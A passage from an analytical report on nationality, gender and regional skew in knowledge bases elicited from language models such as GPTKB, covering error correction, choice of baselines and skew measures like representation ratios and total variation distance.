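In the trial closest to the earlier test, a newer Llama model used fixed search queries on the bare task and rated 79.9% of the triples as true. That is 5 points above the 75% for version 1.5, rather than 20. The description is still a real advantage of version 2.0, since a user of version 1.5 cannot tell which John Martin a triple is about. But as Hu and colleagues point out, the description could also mislead the judge, because a language model wrote it.

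Neither figure is specific to nationality. Ghosh and colleagues give 74.2% for triples about persons, but these also include awards, spouses and dates. Of the 50 unverifiable triples they sampled, 32 had the wrong object, usually something related to the right one. If the same holds for nationality, a typical mistake would be to call an Austrian composer German.

### Correcting a share for wrong labels

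Even an exact accuracy rate would not show how far off a share is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives an example from a different task, in which a language model checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. The model made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, so its 24 errors changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

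Errors in nationality may not cancel out so well. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 people are American. The model gives 2% of them another nationality, which removes 5, and labels 8% of the other 750 as American, which adds 60. The count is 250 − 5 + 60 = 305, so the observed share is 30.5% instead of 25%. In this example, the model correctly classifies 93.5% of the people as American or not American, which is close to the 94.5% accuracy of version 2.0, but it overstates the American share by more than a fifth.

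In general, let *t* be the true share, *s* the fraction of Americans whom the model labels American (the sensitivity), and *f* the fraction of others whom it wrongly labels American (1 minus the specificity). The observed share *p* is then:

p = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction:

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, t = (0.305 − 0.08) / (0.98 − 0.08) = 0.225 / 0.90 = 0.25, which is the 25% from the start. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is with an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for labels produced by a language model.

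Labelling errors distort the shares of small groups the most. If 1% of the people are Kenyan, and the model labels 98% of them correctly but also labels 1% of everyone else as Kenyan, the observed share is 1.97%, almost twice the true share.

The correction requires values for *s* and *f*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration sample, a set of hand-labelled cases. For a knowledge base, one could take Americans and non-Americans from a reliable biographical source and look up the nationality the model gives them.

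The sample has to be fairly large. If a check of 100 non-Americans finds 8 labelled American, the true rate could be anything from 4% to 15%. The corrected American share would then range from 28% down to 19%, even with *s* known exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when *s* − *f* is small, because the formula divides by it. The catalogue study, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, had only three hand-labelled titles from outside one catalogue, and three of the four corrected values for that catalogue were negative.

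It may be easier to sample from the knowledge base itself. In the example, checking the 305 people labelled American would show that 245 (80.3%) are American, and checking the other 695 would show that 5 (0.7%) are. The true share is then 0.305 × 0.803 + 0.695 × 0.007, or 25% again. In practice, one would check only a random sample of each group. This method needs no outside list of people and never gives a negative share.

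Neither method works for people who do not exist, since they have no true nationality. In a sample of 200 entities from version 2.0, Hu and colleagues could not verify 2% and considered another 2% plausible but unconfirmed. Reporting such people separately is better than assigning them to one of the groups.

### Whether accuracy depends on the region

The correction above treats all non-Americans alike. If the model mislabels Kenyans more often than Germans, a rate measured mostly on Germans will give the wrong correction for Kenya. An accuracy gap between regions is itself a bias, and it also affects the shares. Ghosh and colleagues break down the accuracy of version 1.5 by subject area but not by country, and Hu and colleagues give only overall rates for version 2.0. The available evidence on regional gaps comes from tests of other models, and the results conflict.

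*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on questions from a set of 9,045 whose answers are lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables. The models did best on topics from the Americas and Europe and worst on those from Africa and Asia. The paper attributes this to gaps in the training text. But 78% of the questions concern North America, and the questions differ between continents, so those about Africa may be harder. Outside North America, most models scored highest on South America, which training text seems unlikely to cover better than Europe.

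Asking the same questions about every country avoids part of this problem. According to *Place Matters* (2025), Moayeri and colleagues did this with questions on topics such as population size and found consistent gaps between Sub-Saharan Africa and North America.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) also used the same types of question for each country, but its results do not favour the West. It tested eight models on the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. Models often did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany or Spain, and GPT-4 scored nearly 80% for each of the United States, China and India. None of the nine countries is in Africa or South America, where the other studies disagree most. The questions were also multiple choice, so a model could get a quarter of them right by guessing.

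In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), the model Apertus-8B correctly answered 68% of the questions about Africa and 59% of those about Europe. For Velvet-14B, the figures were 66% and 59%. With 341 questions about Africa and 4,288 about Europe, the difference is too large to be chance, but again the two regions had different questions. A quiz writer may choose only the best-known facts about Africa and go into more detail about Europe.

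In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) report another result that favours Africa. They gave models the time in one city and asked for the time in another, using 289 cities in 217 countries. Llama 3 70B, the most accurate of their eight models, did best on African countries and much worse on North America and Oceania. This probably reflects simpler timekeeping more than better knowledge of Africa. Most African countries do not use daylight saving time, which caused a quarter of the errors they examined on the harder version of the task.

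Holtermann and colleagues also found that the model was more accurate for cities with familiar names, which is a more useful finding for people. They measured familiarity by how predictable each name was to the model, a rough guide to how often it had appeared in training. Accuracy was about 54% for pairs of cities with familiar names and 30% for pairs with very unfamiliar ones.

Even within one language, the differences do not follow a simple pattern. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models on each country's vocabulary. Spain had the highest score for eight of them, while Equatorial Guinea and Chile had the lowest averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero for 15 countries, but it rarely answered yes, so its scores reflect cautious answering at least as much as a lack of vocabulary knowledge.

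The test closest to an elicited knowledge base of people is in *Remembering Unequally*, where Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked three models to name the coauthors of 1,596 researchers from eight regions. They compared the answers with two databases, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. On a scale where 1 means complete recall, DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for highly cited researchers and 0.35 for less cited ones against OpenAlex, and 0.21 and 0.09 against Google Scholar. The other two models also did better on highly cited researchers.

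This gap was less clear in parts of Africa. With Google Scholar, the gap was not statistically significant in Sub-Saharan Africa for DeepSeek R1 or in North Africa for Mixtral. With OpenAlex, however, it was significant in every region for both models. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training data may be more balanced there. But the gap would also be small if a model recalled both groups poorly.

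Kalhor and Mashhadi also matched names loosely. They compared only surnames and accepted near matches, so "Wang" would match "Wong". Under a much stricter rule, DeepSeek R1's average score against OpenAlex fell from 0.54 to 0.23. Loose matching could favour regions where many people have short, similar surnames. They also did not distinguish between researchers who share a name.

The evidence for an effect of fame is stronger than for an effect of region. The two are easy to confuse because a random sample of people from one country may be better known than a random sample from another. To separate them in a knowledge base, one could choose people from several countries with similar numbers of Wikipedia articles in different languages and check the same facts about each, such as birth year and nationality. With 300 facts per country, a gap of 10 percentage points would exceed sampling error.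 Repeating the check on a random sample from each country would show the gap that users encounter, including the part due to fame.

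## Baselines: population, recorded people and occupational statistics

Even an accurate share can indicate under-representation against one baseline and over-representation against another. Suppose that women make up 20% of the physicists in a knowledge base. Women are half of the world's population, so the representation ratio against that baseline is 0.4. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) found that women are 11.2% of the physicists in Wikidata, which gives a ratio of 1.8. If a labour survey found that women were 20% of working physicists, the ratio would be 1.

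Comparing a knowledge base with the living population shows whether it represents the world's people equally. Comparing it with people recorded in reference works shows whether the model departs from what encyclopedias already contain, and comparing it with workforce statistics shows whether its mix of occupations matches that of the workforce. A later section covers a fourth baseline, the model's training text.

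### The living population

The usual source of population figures is *World Population Prospects*, the United Nations' official population estimates. According to *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the 2024 edition covers 237 countries and areas from 1950 onwards and draws on 1,910 censuses.

Errors in these estimates are small compared with the skews being measured. The main defect is that the estimates count only the living, whereas a knowledge base also includes the dead. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, of whom just under 7% were alive in 2022. The living make up a much larger share of the historical record. Laouenan, Bhargava and colleagues (2022), in *A cross-verified database of notable people, 3500BC-2018AD*,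 found that about half of the people in their database were still alive.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the nationalities in GPTKB v1.5 with national populations in 2025. They acknowledged the mismatch in dates and wanted only a rough idea of the skew. Current populations are fair to use for that purpose, because a country with ten times its expected share of people would almost certainly still be overrepresented after a correction for dates. The correction might remove the excess for a country with 1.5 times its expected share.

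Today's population also includes children, few of whom are famous, so using it as a baseline overstates the expected share for countries where much of the population is young. Nigeria, for example, has 2.8% of the world's people but 5.8% of its births in 2026.

One remedy is to count only living people in the knowledge base. *Analyzing Race and Country of Citizenship Bias in Wikidata* (Shaik, Ilievski and Morstatter, 2021) suggests excluding anyone with a death date, but a missing death date does not mean that someone is alive. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (Yunus, Chen and Demartini, 2025) treated people without a death date as alive when calculating ages. Before cleaning, 22,946 entries had ages over 100, and the highest was 4,431. A language model can omit death dates too, so the filter should also exclude anyone born more than about 100 years ago or without a birth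 date.

### Weighting the population by birth cohort

The alternative is to keep the dead and adjust the baseline. A birth cohort is everyone born in a given period. For each cohort, one takes the country's share of the world's births and multiplies it by that cohort's share of the people in the knowledge base. The sum of these products is the country's expected share:

expected share = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + …

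Here *w* is the cohort's share of the knowledge base and *s* is the country's share of births in that period. This invented example is for a country whose population has grown more slowly than the world's:

| Born | Share of the knowledge base (w) | Country's share of births (s) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 20% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 1900–1949 | 50% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 1950 or later | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
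| Expected share | | | 3.0% |

If a country has 1% of the world's population today, 3% of the weighted baseline and 6% of the people in the knowledge base, its representation ratio is 6 against today's population but only 2 against the weighted baseline.

The weights have to come from the knowledge base. Using all births in history would give far too much weight to antiquity, since on PRB's figures 47% of everyone ever born was born before the year 1, and hardly any of those people are recorded by name.

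Finding the birth shares is harder. The United Nations series starts in 1950, and PRB gives births by period only for the world as a whole, describing its method as "part science and part art". Earlier cohorts need historical estimates for each country, often for countries that did not yet exist. Births also include many children who died young, so estimates of how many people reached adulthood would be better where they exist. The method should work reasonably well for people born since about 1900, but for earlier centuries it is safer to compare continents than countries.

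For gender, weighting makes little difference, because women have been close to half of the population in every period.

### People in reference works

Wikidata is the obvious source of recorded people, but researchers can also use several smaller databases. Yunus and colleagues counted biographies in English Wikipedia using DBpedia, a database extracted from its articles. Laouenan and colleagues combined Wikidata with the English, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish editions of Wikipedia. *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* (Yu, Ronen and colleagues, 2016) included only people with articles in more than 25 languages.

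| Source | People | Who is included | Main defect as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, in Kronk's download | 6.5 million | Anyone with an entry marked as human | No citizenship for 62% of people |
| English Wikipedia, in the count by Yunus and colleagues | About 740,000 | People with an English article and a DBpedia category such as athlete or judge | One language |
| Laouenan and colleagues | 2.29 million | People with an article in at least one of the seven editions | Only European languages |
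| Yu and colleagues | 11,341 | People with articles in more than 25 languages in 2013 | Only the very famous, placed by birthplace |

The number of Wikipedia languages a database draws on or requires has a large effect on who counts as notable. About a third of the people in the database of Laouenan and colleagues have no English article, including 80% of the French politicians, so using only English pages would have excluded them. Pantheon includes more than 1,000 soccer players but only one American football player, O.J. Simpson. A knowledge base full of American football players would therefore look close to normal compared with English Wikipedia but very unusual compared with Pantheon.

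All four sources depend on what volunteers chose to write about, and people from earlier centuries have had longer to be forgotten. Laouenan and colleagues estimate that 15.2% of notable people drop out of the record per century, or 56% after 500 years. The estimate assumes that the same fraction of people was notable in every age, which nobody can check. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025) estimates past incomes from biographies of famous people, but only for Europe and North America, partly because of language bias in the record.

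### Gender in Wikidata and Wikipedia

Kronk downloaded the records of 6,505,428 people from Wikidata on 6 August 2026. The download may not include everyone in Wikidata, because according to Ghosh and colleagues, humans make up 10% of its 113 million entities, or about 11 million.

Of the 80% with a stated gender, 28.7% were women. The share varied enormously by occupation:

| Occupation | Women |
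|---|---|
| Military commanders | 0.16% |
| Baseball players | 0.6% |
| Mathematicians | 10.1% |
| Computer scientists | 14.8% |
| Opera singers | 50.2% |
| Nurses | 81.4% |
| Beauty pageant contestants | 98.4% |

The overall share of women therefore depends on the mix of occupations. A knowledge base with fewer soldiers and more singers than Wikidata would have a higher share of women even if the share within each occupation were the same.

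Yunus and colleagues found that 17.1% of biographies in English Wikipedia were about women, although the share among newly created articles rose from 7.0% in 2001 to 23.2% in 2022. Laouenan and colleagues give an average of 22.5% for the same edition, even though their data are older. The difference between the two estimates probably comes from the method, since the DBpedia categories that Yunus and colleagues used covered only about 83% of the data on people.

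The female-to-male ratio of about 0.2 that Ghosh and colleagues give for Wikidata comes from Yunus and colleagues, so it describes English Wikipedia. Kronk's percentages give a ratio of 0.40 for Wikidata. A knowledge base with equal numbers of women and men would therefore have a ratio about 2.5 times Wikidata's, not five times.

The share of women also depends on when the people were born. In the database of Laouenan and colleagues, it fell to between 5% and 10% around 1750 and has since risen to between 20% and 30%, depending on the continent. If a model's knowledge base contains a higher proportion of recent people than Wikidata, that alone will raise its share of women. Comparing people born in the same period removes this effect.

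### Citizenship, and the people without any

The countries of Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of the citizenship statements in Kronk's data but 14% of the world's population, a ratio of 3.8. Kronk gives the ratio as 5.50, which does not follow from these percentages.

The most common countries in the Wikidata baseline were the United States (9.5%), Germany (6.5%), Japan (6.5%), France (5.8%), Indonesia (4.1%) and Norway (3.4%). Norway's share is about 50 times its share of the world's population, possibly because someone imported a national register in bulk. The language data has a similar oddity, with Czech accounting for over 7% of statements. It would be hard to fault a language model for producing fewer Norwegians than Wikidata, even though the model would depart from this baseline.

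Only 38% of the people in the data have a stated citizenship, so it matters who the others are. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Values are *missing completely at random* if everyone has the same chance of lacking one. They are *missing at random* if that chance depends only on other recorded facts, such as birth year. Otherwise they are *missing not at random*, which usually means that the chance depends on the missing value itself. Sexual orientation is a clear example of this last kind. Only 0.23% of people in Wikidata have a stated orientation, and three quarters of those are not heterosexual, presumably because editors rarely record heterosexuality.

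Kronk ruled out that values were missing completely at random for all seven attributes tested, including gender, citizenship and occupation. With millions of records, however, the test would detect even a trivial departure from randomness. Kronk then took a random sample of 200,000 people and used regressions to predict whether values were missing from facts such as gender, birth after 1900 and the number of Wikipedia articles about the person. Gender, citizenship, birthplace, language and occupation appeared to be missing at random, meaning that recorded facts could account for the gaps, while ethnicity and sexual orientation did not. If so, one could correct the citizenship shares by giving more weight to people with a recorded citizenship who resemble those without one. But Kronk acknowledges that regressions cannot prove this, because proof would require the missing values.

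It is easier to choose a source with fewer gaps. Citizenship is missing for only about 2% of people in the database of Laouenan and colleagues, who filled many of the gaps from Wikipedia articles.

Shaik and colleagues had earlier compared the citizenship of people in Wikidata with the distribution of the living population by continent. Europe had 57.1% of the people in Wikidata but 8.8% of the world's population. The corresponding shares were 16.5% and 5.5% for North America, 18.1% and 55.3% for Asia, and 0% and 11.9% for Africa.

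Wikidata contains Africans, but Shaik and colleagues counted only the 50 most frequent countries of citizenship, and apparently no African country was among them. The table is therefore useless as a baseline for Africa, because its African count is zero and any knowledge base with a single African would have an infinite representation ratio. The two studies also cannot be compared to see whether Wikidata has become more balanced since 2021, because Shaik and colleagues included all of Europe and Kronk included only western Europe.

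### Workforce statistics

Labour force surveys and censuses count people by occupation and sex, and the International Labour Organization compiles the results for most countries. Their main defect as a baseline is that they cover ordinary workers. The chefs in a knowledge base are mostly television personalities and restaurant owners, so survey data on kitchen workers can't be used to predict how many of them are women. Surveys also describe the present, while the physicists in a knowledge base go back centuries. Some categories, such as saints, monarchs and suffragists, have no employment figures at all.

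Workforce figures are still useful for measuring association bias. If a model links nursing to women more strongly than both Wikidata and workforce figures do, fame alone probably does not explain the exaggeration.

For researchers, publication databases give a closer match, because they count people whose work is on record. They also show that the right baseline varies greatly by country. *On the lack of women researchers in the Middle East & North Africa* (2022) reports that in 2008 women made up 16% of engineering researchers in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Tunisia. A single world figure for women in engineering would be wrong for both countries.

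Counting researchers also gives a different baseline from counting their papers. *Researcher Population Pyramids* (2025) puts the gender gap in cumulative output at 56% in Japan, 52% in Germany and 6% in Bulgaria. If 20% of a country's researchers are women and they publish 56% less than men on average, women account for only about 10% of the papers. A model that learned about scientists mainly from their papers might name women at closer to 10% than 20%, and whether that counts as bias would depend on which baseline is used.

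### A finding of no bias

In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM 4 to recommend 50 real scholars in each of four fields: machine learning, deep learning, reinforcement learning and natural language processing. They repeated each request at three times of day and combined the results. For comparison, they used citation counts and expert judgement to list 50 important scholars in each field.

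The models' lists did not differ significantly from the experts' lists in gender, race or the proportion of scholars from developed countries. All three models named slightly more scholars from developing countries than the experts did. Tian and colleagues conclude that the models show no preference for men, white people or scholars from developed countries.

But men dominate both sets of lists, so comparing the same answers with the world's population would have shown a strong bias towards men. Both conclusions would be correct, because one concerns agreement with the experts and the other equal representation.

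The result is also weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds. If 5 of the 50 scholars on an expert list are women, a model's list could have anywhere from 1 to 12 women without a significant difference on a standard chi-square test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would usually produce. Pooling the four fields into lists of 200 helps, but if the expert list had 20 women, the model's list could still have between 10 and 33 without a significant difference. The race labels are also noisy, because Tian and colleagues used software to guess race from names, and different programs often disagreed. Random labelling errors tend to make two lists look more alike than they are.

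Showing that two lists agree requires an equivalence test. The researcher decides how large a difference would be acceptable, say 5 percentage points, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If about 10% of the scholars are women, the test would need roughly 600 scholars per list to have a good chance of success. Tian and colleagues kept their lists short because they expected longer ones to contain more invented references.

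In a knowledge base with a million people, almost any difference from a baseline will be statistically significant. The size of the difference and its margin of error are more informative than the test result, in small knowledge bases as well as large ones.

### Whether parity is the right target

Researchers disagree about whether an encyclopedic resource should match the population. Yunus and colleagues come close to saying that it should. They compare Wikipedia's 17% with women's share of the world's population, and suggest that for a time editors might stop adding men to the astronaut category or add only women to the scientist category. They also suggest that editors who favour deleting articles could remove some about the over-represented gender.

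The best argument for parity with the population is that unfair selection has shaped every record of notable people. Universities and professions excluded women, and about 80% of Wikipedia's editors are men. Shaik and colleagues add that people outside Europe and North America may have practised science in ways that Eurocentric definitions leave out. A knowledge base that matches Wikidata could therefore just be repeating these exclusions. Of the three baselines, only the population does not depend on who had access to a career or an editor's attention.

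The best argument against parity is that an encyclopedia should describe what happened. Armies barred women from command for most of history, so a reference work with equal numbers of male and female commanders would misrepresent the past. Holding back articles about male astronauts would improve the ratio without adding any information about women. Some evidence also suggests that missing articles are not the main cause of the gap. Yunus and colleagues cite an estimate by Patel and colleagues that Wikipedia's coverage of people is close to 90% complete for each gender. If so, writing all the missing biographies would barely change women's share. But the estimate can only cover people who meet Wikipedia's notability standards, which are part of the dispute.

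The argument against parity is stronger for the overall share. It does not justify a resource that treats people with similar achievements differently. Ghosh and colleagues observe that a skew reflects the training text, which explains the skew but does not justify it either.

Complete lists from outside Wikipedia would allow a direct test for unequal treatment. For example, one could count how many of all members of the Kenyan and Norwegian parliaments since 1970 have an entry in the knowledge base. If it contained 60% of the Norwegians and 20% of the Kenyans, differences in population or in access to office could not explain the gap, because everyone on both lists held the same kind of position. The same lists could be used to check whether female and male members were equally likely to be included. The population would still be the right baseline for judging whether women had a fair chance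 of being elected.

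## Nationality and place: the size of the skew

GPTKB v1.5 has the most detailed published count of nationalities for any elicited knowledge base. Ghosh and colleagues list the ten most frequent beside each country's share of the world's population in 2025, and add that Chinese accounts for only 1%. The last three columns of this table follow from their figures:

| Nationality | Share in v1.5 | Share of population | Difference in points | Representation ratio | Log ratio (base 2) |
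|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 31.5% | 4.3% | +27.2 | 7.3 | +2.9 |
| British | 12.4% | 0.8% | +11.6 | 15.5 | +4.0 |
| French | 3.9% | 0.8% | +3.1 | 4.9 | +2.3 |
| German | 3.6% | 1.0% | +2.6 | 3.6 | +1.8 |
| Indian | 3.6% | 18.2% | −14.6 | 0.20 | −2.3 |
| Canadian | 3.3% | 0.5% | +2.8 | 6.6 | +2.7 |
| Australian | 2.5% | 0.3% | +2.2 | 8.3 | +3.1 |
| Japanese | 2.4% | 1.5% | +0.9 | 1.6 | +0.7 |
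| Italian | 2.3% | 0.7% | +1.6 | 3.3 | +1.7 |
| Russian | 1.4% | 1.8% | −0.4 | 0.78 | −0.4 |
| Chinese | 1.0% | 17.6% | −16.6 | 0.06 | −4.1 |
| All others | 32.1% | 52.5% | −20.4 | 0.61 | −0.7 |

Per capita, Americans are about 130 times as common in the knowledge base as Chinese people. The 1% share for Chinese entities is rounded, but it can't be far off, because Canadian entities have a 3.3% share and outnumber Chinese ones by 3.29 to 1.

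Only three of the world's ten most populous countries (the United States, India and Russia) are represented among the ten most frequent nationalities. The missing seven are China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. Ghosh and colleagues publish no shares for the last six, but none can be higher than the 1.4% for Russians, who rank tenth. Pakistan has 3.9% of the world's people, so the ratio of its share in the knowledge base to its share of world population is at most 0.36. For Nigeria, with 2.9% of the world's people, the limit is 0.48.

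### Ratio, logarithm and distance

The representation ratio (*p* / *q*, where *p* is a country's share of the knowledge base and *q* is its share of the baseline) is easy to read but lopsided. Under-representation always falls between 0 and 1, while over-representation can range from 1 up to 1/*q*, a limit that depends on the country. The United States has 4.3% of the world's people, so its ratio could reach only about 23 even if everyone in the knowledge base were American. India's could reach only about 5.5.

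The ratio also doesn't measure how many people are involved. Britain's ratio is twice America's, but its surplus of 11.6 points is less than half of America's 27.2. The most extreme ratios usually come from very small countries. If Iceland, with about 0.005% of the world's population, had 0.1% of the nationalities, its ratio would be 20, but its surplus would be only about a tenth of a point.

Taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio fixes the lopsidedness, because parity becomes 0, each doubling adds 1 and each halving subtracts 1. On this scale the Chinese are slightly further from parity (−4.1) than the British (+4.0), which is hard to see from the ratios 0.06 and 15.5. Kronk classes a disparity as severe if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2, which means a log ratio below −1 or above +1. By that rule, nine of the eleven nationalities in the table have a severe disparity, all except Japanese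 and Russian.

The log ratio has two weaknesses. It is undefined for a group with no members in the knowledge base, and averaging it over all countries gives Iceland as much weight as India.

Total variation distance describes the whole distribution with one number. It is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Halving avoids double counting, because every point of surplus in one group is also a point of shortfall in another. The result is the share of nationality labels that would have to change for the knowledge base to match the baseline.

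The skew can first be calculated with five groups: Americans, British, Indians, Chinese and everyone else. Americans exceed their share of the world population by 27.2 percentage points and the British by 11.6, a total of 38.8. Indians fall short by 14.6 points, Chinese by 16.6, and everyone else by 7.6, with 51.5% of the nationality labels and 59.1% of the population. About 39 of every 100 labels would therefore have to change for the five groups to match their population shares.

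With all twelve rows of the table, however, the distance rises to 52 points. The data are the same, but the fifth group in the first calculation combined Canadians, Australians and western Europeans, who have a surplus, with Pakistanis and Nigerians, who have a shortage, and these cancel out within a group. Merging groups can lower the distance but never raise it.

A full list of countries could raise the figure above 52 for the same reason. The "all others" row holds 32.1% of the nationalities, and in the worst case all of them belong to the wrong countries, which would bring the total to 84. So the distance is between 52 and 84 points. Two knowledge bases are comparable on this measure only if the analyst groups the countries the same way for both.

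Total variation distance doesn't show which countries are overrepresented or underrepresented, and it changes little when a small country is misrepresented. Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's people, so removing every Kenyan from a knowledge base where they had that share would add only 0.7 points to the distance. The ratio is more informative about how well Kenyans are represented.

### The share of English-speaking countries

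Ghosh and colleagues put the share of English-speaking nations at "almost 44%". Americans and British make up 43.9%, so the "almost 44%" leaves out Canadians and Australians, who are in the same table. Including them raises the share to 49.7%, which is 8.4 times the four countries' 5.9% share of the world's population. Adding Irish people and New Zealanders, who are not in the published table, would probably bring the total above half.

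The correction is modest, but it shows why a group needs a stated list of members. English is also an official language of India, and including Indians would raise the share to 53.3% but cut the ratio to 2.2, because India would add 3.6 points to the numerator and 18.2 to the denominator. Someone could therefore make the skew look larger or smaller by choosing which countries to include.

### Cities and companies

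The United States dominates places and businesses as well as people. Ghosh and colleagues give these shares for the five leading countries in each class:

| Country | Cities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 32% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | not in the top five | 10% |
| Japan | 5.0% | 5% |
| India | 3.2% | 7% |
| China | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| Russia | 2.3% | not in the top five |

Relative to population, the American ratio is 7.4 for cities, almost the same as for people, and 5.1 for companies. The ratio for cities may partly reflect differences in what counts as a city. Many American places with a few hundred inhabitants are legally cities, whereas places of that size in India or France would be villages, and version 1.5 has a separate class of 78,753 villages that the published breakdown does not cover. Counting only cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and comparing them with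 an official list would avoid this problem. For companies, a count of stock-market listings would be a fairer baseline than population, since rich countries have more large firms per head.

The shares are also based on only about 63,000 of the 80,861 cities and about 73,000 of the 122,847 companies in version 1.5. The missing entries presumably have no stated country. They make up 41% of the companies, enough to change the shares considerably if the model leaves out the country more often for, say, American firms.

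China has 4.5% of the companies and 2.7% of the cities, but only 1% of the nationalities. GPT-4.1 may name fewer Chinese people than Chinese places. Some of the difference could also come from the labels, if the model gives a Tang poet's nationality as "Tang dynasty". Laouenan and colleagues found enough values of this kind in Wikidata to create a separate group for China's old regimes. Counting dynastic labels as "Chinese" would raise the 1%, but is very unlikely to produce the more than 17-fold increase needed to match China's share of the world's population.

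### The three versions compared

For version 1, Hu and colleagues report 119,000 Americans, 35,000 British, 18,000 French, 14,000 Germans, 11,000 Japanese, 7,000 Indians and 3,000 Chinese. They do not give a total. The 166,000 nationality triples in the class "person" cannot be used as the total, because the seven counts add up to 207,000 and so must include entities outside that class. Dividing 119,000 by 166,000, which gives 72%, therefore does not measure the American share.

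It is safer to compare the nationalities with each other, because this needs no total. For every 100 Americans, the sources have these numbers of other people:

| Nationality | Version 1 | Version 1.5 | World population |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 29 | 39 | 19 |
| French | 15 | 12 | 19 |
| German | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Japanese | 9 | 8 | 35 |
| Indian | 6 | 11 | 423 |
| Chinese | 2.5 | 3 | 409 |

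Americans make up 57% of people with these seven nationalities in version 1 and 54% in version 1.5, compared with 10% in the real world. GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, and its knowledge base has twice as many entities, but Americans' share is almost unchanged.

The differences further down are harder to interpret. Indians nearly doubled relative to Americans, which could be a real difference between the models. The increase in British people may come from the cleaning, since Ghosh and colleagues counted "English" as British and Hu and colleagues mention no such merge for version 1. Coverage also differs, since the class "person" in version 1 has about 281,000 members, so at least 41% have no nationality, whereas version 1.5 has slightly more nationality triples than people.

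The figures for version 2.0 are good evidence that the American lead persists in a knowledge base from GPT-5.1, but not that it grew. Hu and colleagues give 86,000 for the USA and 1,000 for China, or about 1.2 for China for every 100 for the USA, which looks more skewed than before. But they call this a "region" bias and do not state which relation they counted. If it was "country" or "location" rather than "nationality", the figures include films, companies and buildings. The rounded "1k" for China could also mean anything from 500 to 1,500, which puts the ratio between 57 to 1 and 173 to 1. And the name of China is easy to split between the country, its government and its earlier states, a problem that also inflated the Eurozone in this version.

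Running the same query with the same cleaning rules on all three downloads would settle most of this by making the counting method consistent, although the model and the crawl would still differ between versions.

### How much of the gap Wikidata shares

Part of this gap already exists in Wikidata. Kronk gives citizenship shares for six countries, four of which are in the table for version 1.5:

| Country | Share in v1.5 | Share in Wikidata | Ratio to Wikidata | Ratio to population |
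|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.5% | 9.5% | 3.3 | 7.3 |
| Germany | 3.6% | 6.5% | 0.55 | 3.6 |
| Japan | 2.4% | 6.5% | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| France | 3.9% | 5.8% | 0.68 | 4.9 |

The knowledge base has more German, Japanese and French people than their countries' populations would predict, but fewer than Wikidata does. Only Americans are heavily overrepresented in both comparisons.

Americans exceed their share of the population by 27.2 percentage points. Wikidata accounts for 5.2 of those points, which leaves 22.0, or 81% of the gap. On the log scale, 60% of the gap remains, since the log ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.7. The two percentages are equally correct, but the first is based on how many labels are out of place and the second on how many times too common Americans are.

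With people grouped into these four countries and everyone else, the total variation distance between the knowledge base and the population is 34 points. The distance from Wikidata is 22 points, about two thirds as large.

Kronk gives no Wikidata share for Britain, India or China, but the list of the most common citizenships ends with Norway at 3.4%, so their shares should be lower. In that case, Britain's share of the knowledge base is at least 3.7 times its share of Wikidata, and India's is at least 1.06 times. Indians therefore have only a fifth of the share expected from world population, but are at least as common in the knowledge base as in Wikidata. The minimum for Britain is less reliable because Wikidata treats the United Kingdom before 1927 as a separate state, which splits British citizens between the two and lowers both shares.

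The knowledge base is far more American than Wikidata, but only somewhat more Western. Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of the citizenship statements in Kronk's data. In version 1.5, Americans, British, French, Germans and Canadians alone make up 54.7%, and the Dutch, Swedes and others would raise that share.

The older figures from Shaik and colleagues show a skew in the same direction. Americans and Canadians account for 34.8% in version 1.5, more than double North America's 16.5% in Wikidata. Europe's share in version 1.5 would be only 55.7% even if every nationality outside the published figures were European, which is still below its 57.1% in Wikidata.

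Hu and colleagues cite the same study for their claim that version 1 is more biased towards English-speaking nationalities than Wikidata is. Shaik and colleagues grouped countries by continent and published no figure for English-speaking ones, so their data do not test that claim directly. Kronk's figures support it, at least for the United States.

Problems with the baseline could shift these results. Kronk's shares are percentages of 5.2 million citizenship statements about 2.5 million people, or 2.1 per person. Dual citizenship is too rare to plausibly explain that average, which suggests that the download repeated some statements. If people with longer records have more repeats, the shares of the best-documented countries are inflated. Using the database of Laouenan and colleagues would make the comparison firmer.

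### How certain the shares are

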